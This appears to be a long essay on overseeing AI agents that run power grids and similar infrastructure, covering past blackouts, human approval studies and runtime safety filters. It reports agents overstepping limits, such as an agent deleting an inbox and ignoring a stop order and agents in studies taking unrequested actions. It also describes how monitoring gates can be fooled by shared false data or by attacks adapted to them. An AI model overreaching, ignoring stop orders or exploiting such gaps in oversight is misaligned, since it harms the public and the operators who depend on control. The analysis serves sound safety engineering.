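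BTW Media argues that the software was only partly to blame, because poor planning, overgrown trees and weak coordination had already left the grid less resilient than its operators thought. That is right, but working alarms would still have given the operators most of an hour to act. In Spain in 2025, perfect alarms at 12:32 would have given operators little more than a minute.

Even without operational control, an AI agent that sorts alarms for busy operators could recreate the situation of 2003. If it wrongly dismissed a group of warnings as duplicates, the operators' screens would again show no warnings.

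### A five-second pause in 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 happened too fast for people to diagnose, but a machine interrupted it. Regulators traced the start of the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Normally such a rule keeps a large sale from disturbing the market. That afternoon, other programs were trading rapidly with one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster as the market fell.

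The E-Mini contracts lost 5 percent of their value within four and a half minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the Chicago exchange's computers then stopped trading in them for five seconds, at 2:45:28 p.m. The exchange had designed this pause to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a set level. It kept accepting new orders during the pause. Buyers came in, selling pressure eased and prices stabilised.

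Nobody can work out in five seconds why a market is crashing. The exchange had decided long before which conditions would trigger the pause. The pause delayed the collapse long enough for other traders and their programs to respond.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the rally that followed. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. But according to FIA, far fewer orders were waiting in the market after the pause than before, and some shares still traded at absurd prices, a few at a penny. Members of a regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news set off the next fall (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

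A power grid can't pause the way an exchange can. Cloud companies come closer, because they can often freeze all configuration changes while engineers look for a fault, though the traffic keeps coming.

### What automation does to the people who supervise it

The comparison so far has assumed operators who know their system well and are paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted this would stay true once machines did most of the work. She studied process plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the automation and take over when it failed.

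Monitoring is the weaker part of that arrangement. Experiments on attention have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms failed. When FirstEnergy's alarms failed twenty years later, nobody noticed for an hour and a half.

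Taking over from an automatic system is also hard because people who have only been watching it lack the mental picture that manual operators have of the plant's current state and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this picture, and people rarely have half an hour to do so in an emergency. Manual skill also fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots repeatedly. People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

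Automation can also hide a problem as it develops. If a pipe slowly blocks, a controller can keep the flow normal by opening a valve a little further each hour, until the valve is fully open and the flow drops suddenly. An AI agent could do the same across a whole power grid, rerouting power around a weakening line to keep every reading normal until it ran out of alternatives. Operators would not see that anything was wrong until then.

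Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on older studies rather than an experiment, and control rooms have improved since 1983. But the main problem it describes is more serious with AI agents. If a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, its staff can't check those decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and each of the cost-cutting agent's steps looked acceptable.

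Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to language-model agents. They contend that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires, because people get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning what they see. Experienced programmers, for instance, tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate supervisors before they tire, maintain their practical skills and add deliberate pauses before important decisions. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and people writing essays, so we can only guess how quickly grid operators would lose their skills.

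Control rooms offer little direct evidence so far. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI-based decision support as "still in its infancy" in the control rooms of transmission operators. One early tool, GridOptions, suggests plans for relieving overloaded lines but leaves the choice and the switching to operators. These operators still get daily practice, which is an advantage over autonomous control.

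### Experiments on approving agents' actions

Researchers have learned more about people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent doing office work. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the copying.

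The volunteers approved 55 percent of unsafe requests with an ordinary approval prompt. They approved 33 percent when the display also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions. The best display presented the same facts but stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one, which reduced unsafe approvals to 24 percent. This last improvement could be due to chance, since only 20 volunteers saw each display. Volunteers also rejected slightly more harmless requests as the displays became more detailed.

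The same approach might have caught the cost-cutting agent. An operator can learn very little from a request to turn down one power plant by 5 MW. If the request also showed how much spare capacity the agent had removed near the cities that month, it would be much harder to approve without checking. But somebody would have to build a display that calculated the right total, and even the best display in the experiment did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps.

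Better review took longer, with a median decision time of 33 seconds using the best display and 16 seconds using the ordinary prompt. In Spain, the lines to France disconnected 24 seconds after the first large transformer did, so an operator carefully reading a single approval request could have missed everything between those two events.

Time also limits how many actions people can review. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests would take 2 hours and 45 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and 1,000 would take more than nine hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard which refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one which refers five, because each request uses up attention and the reviewer starts to approve without looking.

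Many users give up on reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help people stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants first set a rule for each type of action, such as spending money or deleting something: always allow it, never allow it, or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their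 140 rules, so most decisions had to wait until the agent was already working. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, about 60 percent of those it attempted, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. People who reviewed every action blocked more.

None of these participants was a trained operator, which probably matters a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Experience may also change how people supervise agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*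 (2026), Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

In one respect, though, the experiments were easier than working in a control room. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and the sessions lasted about 20 minutes. An operator might approve thousands of sensible actions over several months before a dangerous one appeared. Error rates on a grid could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies. The studies do show that a person's approval of an action is, on its own, poor evidence that anyone has understood it.

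### Why stopping an agent can be dangerous

A person who has doubts about an agent can try to switch it off. This works well for an agent drafting emails, provided it obeys. Yan recounts a case in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to. If an agent controls infrastructure, stopping it can cause problems even when it obeys.

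The agent may be halfway through a task when an operator stops it. Suppose it is moving 600 MW of generation from one power plant to another, and lowers the first plant's output before raising the second's. If the operator stops it between the two steps, the grid is 600 MW short. The Spanish operators' work with the reactors could also have been interrupted partway. They switched several off while the voltage was low, intending to manage the voltage again afterwards, and some were still off when it rose. If an agent had been doing the switching and someone had stopped it at 12:25 because its actions looked erratic, none of the five reactors would have come back on at 12:26 unless a person had taken over immediately.

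An agent's last command can also stay in force after the agent has stopped, and leaving a system as it is can be the wrong choice if conditions are changing. At 12:11 that day, the Spanish and French operators set a direct-current link to export a constant 1,000 MW from Spain to France to help calm the swings, which made sense at the time. Twenty-two minutes later, Spain was rapidly losing power plants, but the link kept exporting until 12:33:24, when it became the last connection to fail.

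Once an agent is switched off, someone or something has to do its job. Bainbridge distinguished processes that can be shut down simply and cheaply from those that have to be kept stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A power grid is the second kind. If an agent has been adjusting 200 batteries every minute, three people at keyboards can't replace it, and an older control program can do so only if the company has kept it working and up to date. Replacing agents is harder still if several companies use the same model, because a serious flaw in it might force them all to switch off their agents on the same day, and they would need help from the same specialists.

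Staff who haven't run the system by hand in years may do more harm than the agent would. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, and training them on simulators if that was impractical. She admitted that no simulator can prepare people for faults nobody has thought of, so they also need to practise solving unfamiliar problems. She concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because it gives people the least practice. A company that bought an agent to save on staff would be reluctant to pay for that training.

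Stopping a misbehaving agent can still be the right choice. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers brought working machines back into service by switching off an automatic failover. They knew what the failover did and what would happen without it. A company that gives an agent operational control needs to know the same about the agent. It has to decide beforehand what state the agent should leave the system in and what will take over, and it has to know who has practised the handover recently.

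### Slow build-up and fast collapse

In the hypothetical case of the cost-cutting agent, people had about a month to notice the shrinking margins, up to half an hour to act after the first line failed, and only seconds or minutes once lines began to overload one another. The real cases followed much the same course. In Spain, voltage was unstable for weeks before the grid collapsed in under a minute and a half, and in Ohio, operators had an afternoon to intervene.

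People can intervene well during the slow build-up if they can see what is happening. They can ask why the voltage has been behaving oddly since January, delay maintenance or start a plant that takes 90 minutes to warm up. They most need a measurement of the remaining margin. Spain's operators could see the voltage, which was within its limits until the last minute, but not how much capacity they had left to control it. The expert panel recommended that operators be able to see this reserve in real time and that they investigate unexpected disconnections of power plants during normal operation. AI that monitors the grid without controlling it could help by searching for such patterns continuously.

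Once the fast phase begins, only decisions made earlier can affect the result. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they should not build the plant. The response also has to suit the failure. In Spain, the automatic disconnection of customers was designed for falling frequency and was useless against rising voltage.

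An agent can speed up a slow build-up. In the earlier example of five lines that supply a city, the agent used up the protection against a line failure in eleven weekly steps. An engineer who reviewed the margins monthly would have had two chances to stop it. If the agent took one step an hour, it would reach the same point in eleven hours, between one day shift and the next. The operator can keep the build-up slow by limiting how much margin an agent may use up before a person reviews the total.

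## Whether safety envelopes and interlocks can contain an AI controller

When people have only seconds to respond to a failure, the safeguard that stops a misbehaving agent has to work automatically. Engineers have built such safeguards for decades, often for controllers too complicated to test fully. In runtime assurance, a separate mechanism checks an untrusted controller while it runs and overrides it when it would otherwise leave its safety envelope, which is the set of states it may enter or actions it may take.

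In May 2016, such a safeguard rescued a student pilot over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how he passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, which then dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still yelling at him over the radio when a program on board rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The program needed no information about why the jet was diving. Such safeguards are attractive for AI mainly because they can override a controller without anyone having to understand its reasoning.

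### The Simplex design

The F-16 program is an example of a design called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. It combines an untrusted controller with a monitor and a simple, trusted fallback controller. They repeat the same steps many times:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
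2. The monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Step 3 is stricter than checking whether the next state is acceptable. A car two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but at 100 miles per hour it is going to. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the smaller set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. For a car at speed v, a distance d from the wall, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the recovery region is

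v² ≤ 2ad

If a vehicle's brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second and a wall is 50 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is about 28 metres per second, or roughly 100 kilometres per hour. At that speed the monitor has to brake immediately, even though the next 50 metres of road are clear.

With runtime assurance, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. A company could therefore update the language model in its agent every month. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

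Engineers also have to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. If the switch happens as soon as the danger has passed, the controller may propose the same command again, and the system can switch back and forth until equipment wears out. They can instead have the fallback stay in control until some condition is met, such as a person checking what happened.

### Shields

A shield does a similar job for a program that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

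The shield stops the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank still has room, but the valve could let in 6 litres before the program is allowed to close it, and there may be no outflow in that time.

Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such rules by treating the problem as a game. In the game for the tank, which has 602 states, one player sets the valve and the other chooses the worst inflow and outflow the model allows. A computer finds every state from which the first player can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states. The shield allows all other actions, so the program can still learn how to save energy.

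The shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe choices after the program makes them. A program whose unsafe choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. If someone later removed it to save time or money, the program might behave much worse than it did with the shield on.

Shields need a list of possible actions, and a language-model agent that writes its own commands doesn't have one. An operator can create one by limiting the agent to a few fixed commands, such as opening a named line or setting a named power plant's output.

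### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the controller's command entirely, which can be abrupt. A control barrier function corrects the command only as much as necessary. In *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), an engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a simple version, every command then has to satisfy

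dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer sets. The system may move towards the edge, but only more and more slowly.

Suppose the tank has an adjustable valve. Let h be the remaining capacity in litres, which is 100 minus the level, and let α be 0.1 per second. Each litre the tank gains reduces h by one litre, so the net inflow can be at most 0.1 × (100 − level) litres per second.

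| Level (litres) | h | Limit on net inflow (litres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 102 | −2 | −0.2, so the level has to fall |

If an agent asks for a net inflow of 2 litres per second at a level of 90, the filter lowers it to 1, the permitted value closest to the request. In mathematical terms, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter chooses the command u that

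minimises (u − u_agent)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

An agent that kept requesting the maximum would bring the level to about 96 after another ten seconds, and the tank would never quite fill. The last row of the table matters because sensor noise or an error in the model can push a real system past the safe limit. Enforcing the same inequality then brings it back, if the tank can drain fast enough.

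Engineers can adjust how early the filter intervenes by changing α. With α at 1, the agent could add 2 litres per second until the level reached 98. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems with a single setting of this kind.

A similar rule could have slowed the agent that raised the load on five power lines by one percentage point a week. The city could withstand the loss of a line only if the lines were loaded to 80 percent or less. If the filter let the agent close a tenth of the remaining gap to 80 percent each week, the loading would rise from 70 percent to about 77 in eleven weeks and never reach 80. But if an engineer had set the limit at each line's rating, 100 percent, the filter would have allowed every one-point step up to 90. The mathematics works for either limit,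 so checking it wouldn't reveal the engineer's mistake.

### Independent safety systems and hard interlocks

A monitor can fail together with the controller if both run on the same computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that in the original Simplex design, an operating system crash could disable the monitor or the fallback. One remedy, described in *S3A* (2012), is to move the monitor and the fallback to a dedicated processor.

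Chemical plants usually go further in separating the safety system from the ordinary control system. A safety instrumented system typically has its own sensor, logic and valve or switch. If the pressure in a reactor passes a fixed value, for example, the logic cuts the heating, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. Engineers design such systems under the international standard IEC 61511. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) required the process to stay in its safe state until a reset, and required a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the logic. A 2016 edition, which BSI adopted as a British standard (*Functional safety*, 2017), has since replaced it.

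The standard grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A function at level 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times, and each higher level fails a tenth as often. Level 4 is the highest, and IEC advised plants to avoid needing it because it is so hard to achieve and maintain.

The standard gives ordinary control systems much less credit for reducing risk. Unless a company builds such a system to the standard, it can't claim that the system cuts risk by a factor of 10 or more, and it must assume that the system will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An AI controller would presumably fall under the same rule. The standard would then suit AI unusually well, because it already assumes that the main controller will eventually do the wrong thing.

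The calculation depends on how often the controller causes trouble. If it does so once in 11 years and a level 2 safety function backs it up, an accident happens about once in 1,100 to 11,000 years. With the same safety equipment, an agent that ran the plant so close to its limits that it needed the safety function every year would have an accident about once in 100 to 1,000 years.

Independence has also become harder to demonstrate. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes a shift away from safety systems that are unconnected to the control system. In newer designs, the two systems may share a network and an engineer's workstation, and a few designs run both functions on the same logic unit. Suppliers compensate with access controls and different hardware or software inside the unit. These measures may be adequate, but an agent with access to a shared workstation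 would be much closer to the safety logic than an agent in an older plant.

A hard interlock can work without software. In an elevator, for instance, a switch on the door can break the motor's circuit, so the car can't move while the door is open. No command from an AI controller would change that unless someone had given the controller a way to bypass the switch.

Interlocks and safety instrumented systems work well against dangers that a sensor can measure in one place, such as pressure in a vessel. But no sensor can measure whether a region would survive the loss of two power lines, which has to be calculated from a model of the grid, including equipment that hasn't failed yet. The strongest safeguards therefore protect equipment from an AI controller better than they protect the wider system.

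### A gate that tests actions in a model of the grid

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate between a language-model agent and a power grid. The agent cannot control the equipment directly and can only propose commands from a fixed set, such as opening a line, changing a power plant's output or disconnecting some customers. The gate checks that the command has the right form, applies it to a model of the grid and calculates the resulting power flows. It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, no line or plant exceeds its limits, and customers lose no more power than the rules allow. Otherwise, it blocks the command and sends a person a list of the violations.

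Rafy tested the gate on a 14-bus grid. A random generator proposed the actions in place of a real language model, and it produced 421 unsafe ones in 500 trials that simulated an attack. Checking only the form of the commands stopped none of them, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. The gate stopped all 421 and blocked no safe actions.

The perfect score shows only that the software followed its own rules, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe. A more useful test gave the gate wrong information. With errors of up to 20 percent in measured demand, the gate accepted 5.6 percent of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed, it accepted 30 percent. If the model gives a line's limit as 100 MW and the real limit is 80 MW, the gate will approve a flow of 95 MW.

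An error in the ratings did more harm than errors in demand because it overstated every line's capacity, while the demand errors partly cancelled out. Ratings also change with the weather, since a line can carry less on a hot, still day. Rafy suggests adding margins to the ratings and checking that measurements are recent, though this would block more safe actions.

The gate examined only the state immediately after one action. It did not calculate what would happen if a line then failed, so it would have approved all the steps that left the city with five lines unprotected. Adding an N-1 check, which does calculate this, would fix that particular gap. On a grid this small, it would take about 20 more calculations, and the gate's whole check typically took less than a millisecond.

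### When the agent and its checker share a mistake

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) stud
ied what happens when an agent and its gate rely on the same wrong data. Xia simulated a feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to customers, with 123 buses and 26 solar power systems. An agent or another program asks to let some solar systems export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5 percent above normal. Xia tested 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to that limit.

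One gate calculated the effect of each request using the same estimate of the feeder's condition as the agent. The estimate was built from a few measurements, demand forecasts and reports from the solar systems. The gate approved 3 percent of unsafe requests when the data was accurate, but 95 percent when the solar reports were false, even though it ran standard tests for bad data.

The false reports made the estimated voltage too low, which led the agent to request more power and the gate to allow it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because a single fault caused both errors. Tests for bad data check whether measurements contradict one another, but a local feeder has so few measurements that a false report may contradict almost none of them. Asking the solar systems to report again barely helped, because the new reports came from the same source and repeated the same false values.

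Xia's alternative gate read up to four customers' electricity meters near the solar systems. It added the predicted voltage rise to each meter's reading and rejected the request if the total was too high. If there was room, it also tried a quarter or half of the change first and compared the actual effect with the prediction. This gate approved 3.1 percent of unsafe requests, but none that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent.

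The way the gate used the meters mattered as much as having them. When Xia fed the same four meter readings into the general estimate, the false reports mostly outweighed them. With both methods set to reject similar numbers of safe requests, the general estimate let through 32 percent of unsafe requests, while the direct check let through 8 percent.

The independent gate was weaker against attacks that Xia adapted to it. These attacks showed that the gate still relied on the solar reports to predict the rise in voltage, so Xia changed it to use the operator's own settings instead. Attacks designed for the improved gate still got 20 percent of unsafe requests through, compared with 78 percent for the estimate that included the meter readings.

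This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. When the operator's records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of a three-phase feeder, the shared-evidence gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 12 percent for the independent gate. The independent gate's meters were only partly independent in this case, because the same faulty records listed each meter's phase.

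The independent gate gave more protection but also rejected more safe requests, 22 percent compared with 3 percent for the gate with shared evidence. These safe requests were all within 1 percent of the voltage limit, and most of the rejected ones were very close to it. Simply adding a safety margin was a much worse tradeoff. A 0.5 percent margin rejected 51 percent of safe requests and still let through 71 percent of unsafe ones under attack. A 1 percent margin rejected every safe request and still let through 22 percent of the unsafe ones.

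Process engineers have long had rules about failures that share a cause. The IEC told plants to assess whether protective layers could fail together, for example because the same material clogs both a relief valve and a sensor. For systems with learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different methods or different kinds of sensors.

Xia also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as the agent. With no gate, they read the meters in 89 to 100 percent of runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false solar data broke the voltage limit. The shared-evidence gate did worse, which suggests that a capable agent can sometimes catch a mistake that its supervisor would miss.

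But the agents didn't always check. After reading a note saying verification was unnecessary, the smallest model approved two unsafe requests without looking at a meter, and a larger one approved an unsafe request after reading meters in the wrong places. Wrong phase records led to five more violations. An enforced gate would have reduced these eight violations to one.

When Xia offered the gate to two of the models as an optional tool, they used it in at least 93 percent of runs, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved. A compulsory check is still worth having because it doesn't depend on the agent choosing to use it, but it can't be more reliable than the evidence it uses. These tests covered one family of models on one small feeder, so the percentages may be quite different for other models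 or feeders.

### A fallback that exists and works in time

Simplex depends on a fallback that can take over in a dangerous situation and make it safe. A car can stop and an F-16 can pull up, but a power grid may have no equally simple action that makes it safe.

Even blocking a command can be dangerous. A sensible limit on how many customers an agent may disconnect would normally prevent harm. In Ohio in 2003, cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand could have prevented a much larger blackout, but such a limit might have blocked that action.

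Engineers reply that a safe state doesn't have to be a stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which can't stand still but can fly in a safe circle. The equivalent for a grid might be to run extra power plants near the cities, which is more expensive. But the grid may not reach that state in time. In Spain in 2025, the fastest available plant in the south needed 90 minutes to start, so a monitor that relied on it would have had to act that long before the danger. An operator could keep the plant running at low output instead, but that costs money every day.

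Another reply is to test the fallback continuously. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't need to prove in advance that a fallback always works. Before each command, the system looks for a plan that would bring it to safety afterwards. If it can't find one, it rejects the command and follows the last plan that passed the check. In simulations, this prevented collisions among groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

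This would be a good test for a grid agent, which would lose permission to reduce its margins once no recovery plan was left. But a grid plan for the next 90 minutes depends on much more than an aircraft's plan for the next few seconds, including the weather, customers and neighbouring operators.

The fallback might also be older software or the staff. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), US and allied security agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to limit AI's active control when no person is involved. The older software is probably better for fast failures, but it has to be able to handle the situation the agent has created, which may not have arisen when the software ran the grid itself.

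### Envelopes based on a wrong model

The guarantees of shields and barrier functions hold only if the model behind them is right. In the tank example, suppose a new pump can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may need to hold 102. Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition explicitly.

Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If they had assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would have prevented the valve from opening above about 90 litres. Wabersich and colleagues prove that their filter keeps a system within its limits under disturbances up to a given size. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system can still stay within a somewhat larger region, so an engineer can leave a margin between that region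 and danger.

Neither result helps if the model leaves something out. An envelope that limits the current on each line won't stop the voltage from rising too high, as it did in Spain.

The best protection is probably to compare the model's predictions with measurements as the agent works. Xia's gate did this by trying part of a change first. If the voltage rises by 1 percent when the model predicted 0.5 percent, the gate can stop before making the rest of the change and call an engineer. This doesn't work for actions that can't be divided into steps, such as opening a power line. A small step also reveals errors only in the part of the model it tests.

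### Local checks that all pass

The IEC told plant engineers to list process states that are safe individually but dangerous together. Suppose three units can each send up to 40 tonnes of gas an hour to a shared flare that can burn 100. Releasing gas is the right response for one unit in trouble, but if all three do it at once, the flare gets 120 tonnes an hour, more than it can burn. Protection relays had a similar combined effect in the Iberian blackout.

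One reply is to derive the local limits from a limit on the whole system. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does this with contracts, which specify how each component will behave as long as the others behave in certain ways. Engineers prove that the contracts together keep the whole system safe, and a monitor enforces each one. For the flare, a contract could limit each unit to 33 tonnes per hour. Limits on individual cloud load balancers would also need to be derived from a limit on the whole system.

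Contracts suit a plant or a grid under one owner, but they are much harder to apply to a million household agents that belong to different people and use different companies' software. The grid operator would need to know roughly how many agents there are and get their suppliers to accept a limit. A simpler version might require car chargers to wait a random time before switching on, which would spread out a sudden jump in demand without requiring a proof about the whole grid.

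Fixed shares also waste capacity. If only one unit has trouble, it could safely send all 40 tonnes to the flare, but its contract limits it to 33. A central controller could reassign the unused capacity, but all the units would then depend on that controller and its data.

Safeguards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one program that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. Avoiding the ground might take it into that airspace. Engineers can rank the dangers and program the aircraft to handle the most urgent one first, or build a combined system that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both. The combined system performs better but costs much more and takes longer to develop.

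### The cost of wide margins

Suppose each of the five lines to the city can carry 100 MW. Lowering the limit from 80 to 60 percent, so that the city could survive losing two lines rather than one, cuts the supply from 400 MW to 300 MW. If power from plants near the city costs $20 more per megawatt-hour, replacing the missing 100 MW costs about $17.5 million a year. The company pays this every year, including the many years in which it would not have lost two lines at once.

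Managers will face pressure to loosen the envelope, especially after a long period without accidents. An agent could add to this pressure without breaking any rules, for example by reporting each month how much money the limit had cost. It might also operate right up to the limit all the time. Human operators often leave a margin out of caution, so a limit that was adequate for them could be too loose for such an agent.

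Staff may also switch off a safeguard that interrupts too often. Because of this risk, the developers of the F-16 program ranked preventing crashes below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, the developers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers then aimed for the program to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, later than an alert pilot would.

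A grid can't copy that solution if its recovery takes an hour, but engineers have other ways to make safety cheaper. Better measurements can replace some of the margin, as Xia's meters did. The operator can also penalize the agent for using spare capacity, so that it uses it only when the savings are large. And the company can withhold the authority to change limits from both the agent and the managers whose budgets benefit. The 61508 Association similarly recommends that process plants have different teams work on control and safety where possible.

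Slowing the agent down also reduces the safety margin needed. If the agent can raise the loading by one point per hour and the fallback needs 90 minutes, the monitor has to step in at 78.5 percent to keep the loading from exceeding 80. If the agent can add only one point per week, the monitor can wait until the loading is almost 80. But limiting the agent's speed doesn't slow other changes, so the operator would still need a margin for those. On a hot afternoon, for example, customers might raise the loading by several points in an hour.

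## How much damage would be physical and how long repair would take

If an agent gets past its safeguards and brings down a system, the harm depends largely on how long the system stays down. Service may return as soon as engineers correct the software, or operators may have to restart undamaged equipment piece by piece. If the failure destroyed equipment, the company has to repair or replace it, which can take years.

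Protective devices disconnect equipment before it burns out, so they have the most influence on whether a failure leads to a slow restart or a long repair. How quickly a system restarts depends on what it needs to start. A cloud company's servers still have electricity after a bad configuration change, but most power plants need electricity from the grid to start.

Software faults can take many hours to fix even when no equipment is damaged. The AWS outage of October 2025 damaged no servers but lasted about 14 and a half hours, only an hour less than Spain took to restore its whole transmission grid after it collapsed that April. Bad software can also make devices unusable without mechanical damage. In February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems, and the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack also cut the wind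 turbine maker Enercon's remote contact with about 5,800 turbines, though they kept generating. An agent that sent faulty software to every controller on a grid could make a similar repair effort necessary.

### Black start

Most large power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black-start plant can start without help from the grid, as FERC, the US federal energy regulator, explains. It is usually a hydroelectric plant, which needs little more than power to open its gates, or a gas turbine with a diesel generator beside it. Operators then rebuild the grid in stages:

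1. The black-start plant starts up and sends power along a line to a larger plant.
2. The larger plant uses that power to start its own equipment.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks, matching each block to what the plants can supply.
4. The plants and their customers form an island, a small grid running by itself. Operators match its frequency to that of a neighbouring island and join the two.

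A newly restarted island is fragile because it is small. Suppose an island has 200 MW of plants running, and operators connect a district that normally uses 10 MW. After hours without power, every refrigerator and heater there switches on at once, so the district draws 20 MW, a tenth of what the island can produce. The frequency drops, and if relays then disconnect a plant, the operators have to start again. The extra 10 MW would barely change the frequency of a full-sized grid. Voltage on the island also tends to rise, because the first lines to come back carry very little power.

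### How Spain and Portugal restarted

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 left nearly all the equipment intact. Power from France reached the Hernani substation in northern Spain at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica. The first customers got power back at 13:07, but they used only 31 MW, about a thousandth of the demand Spain had lost.

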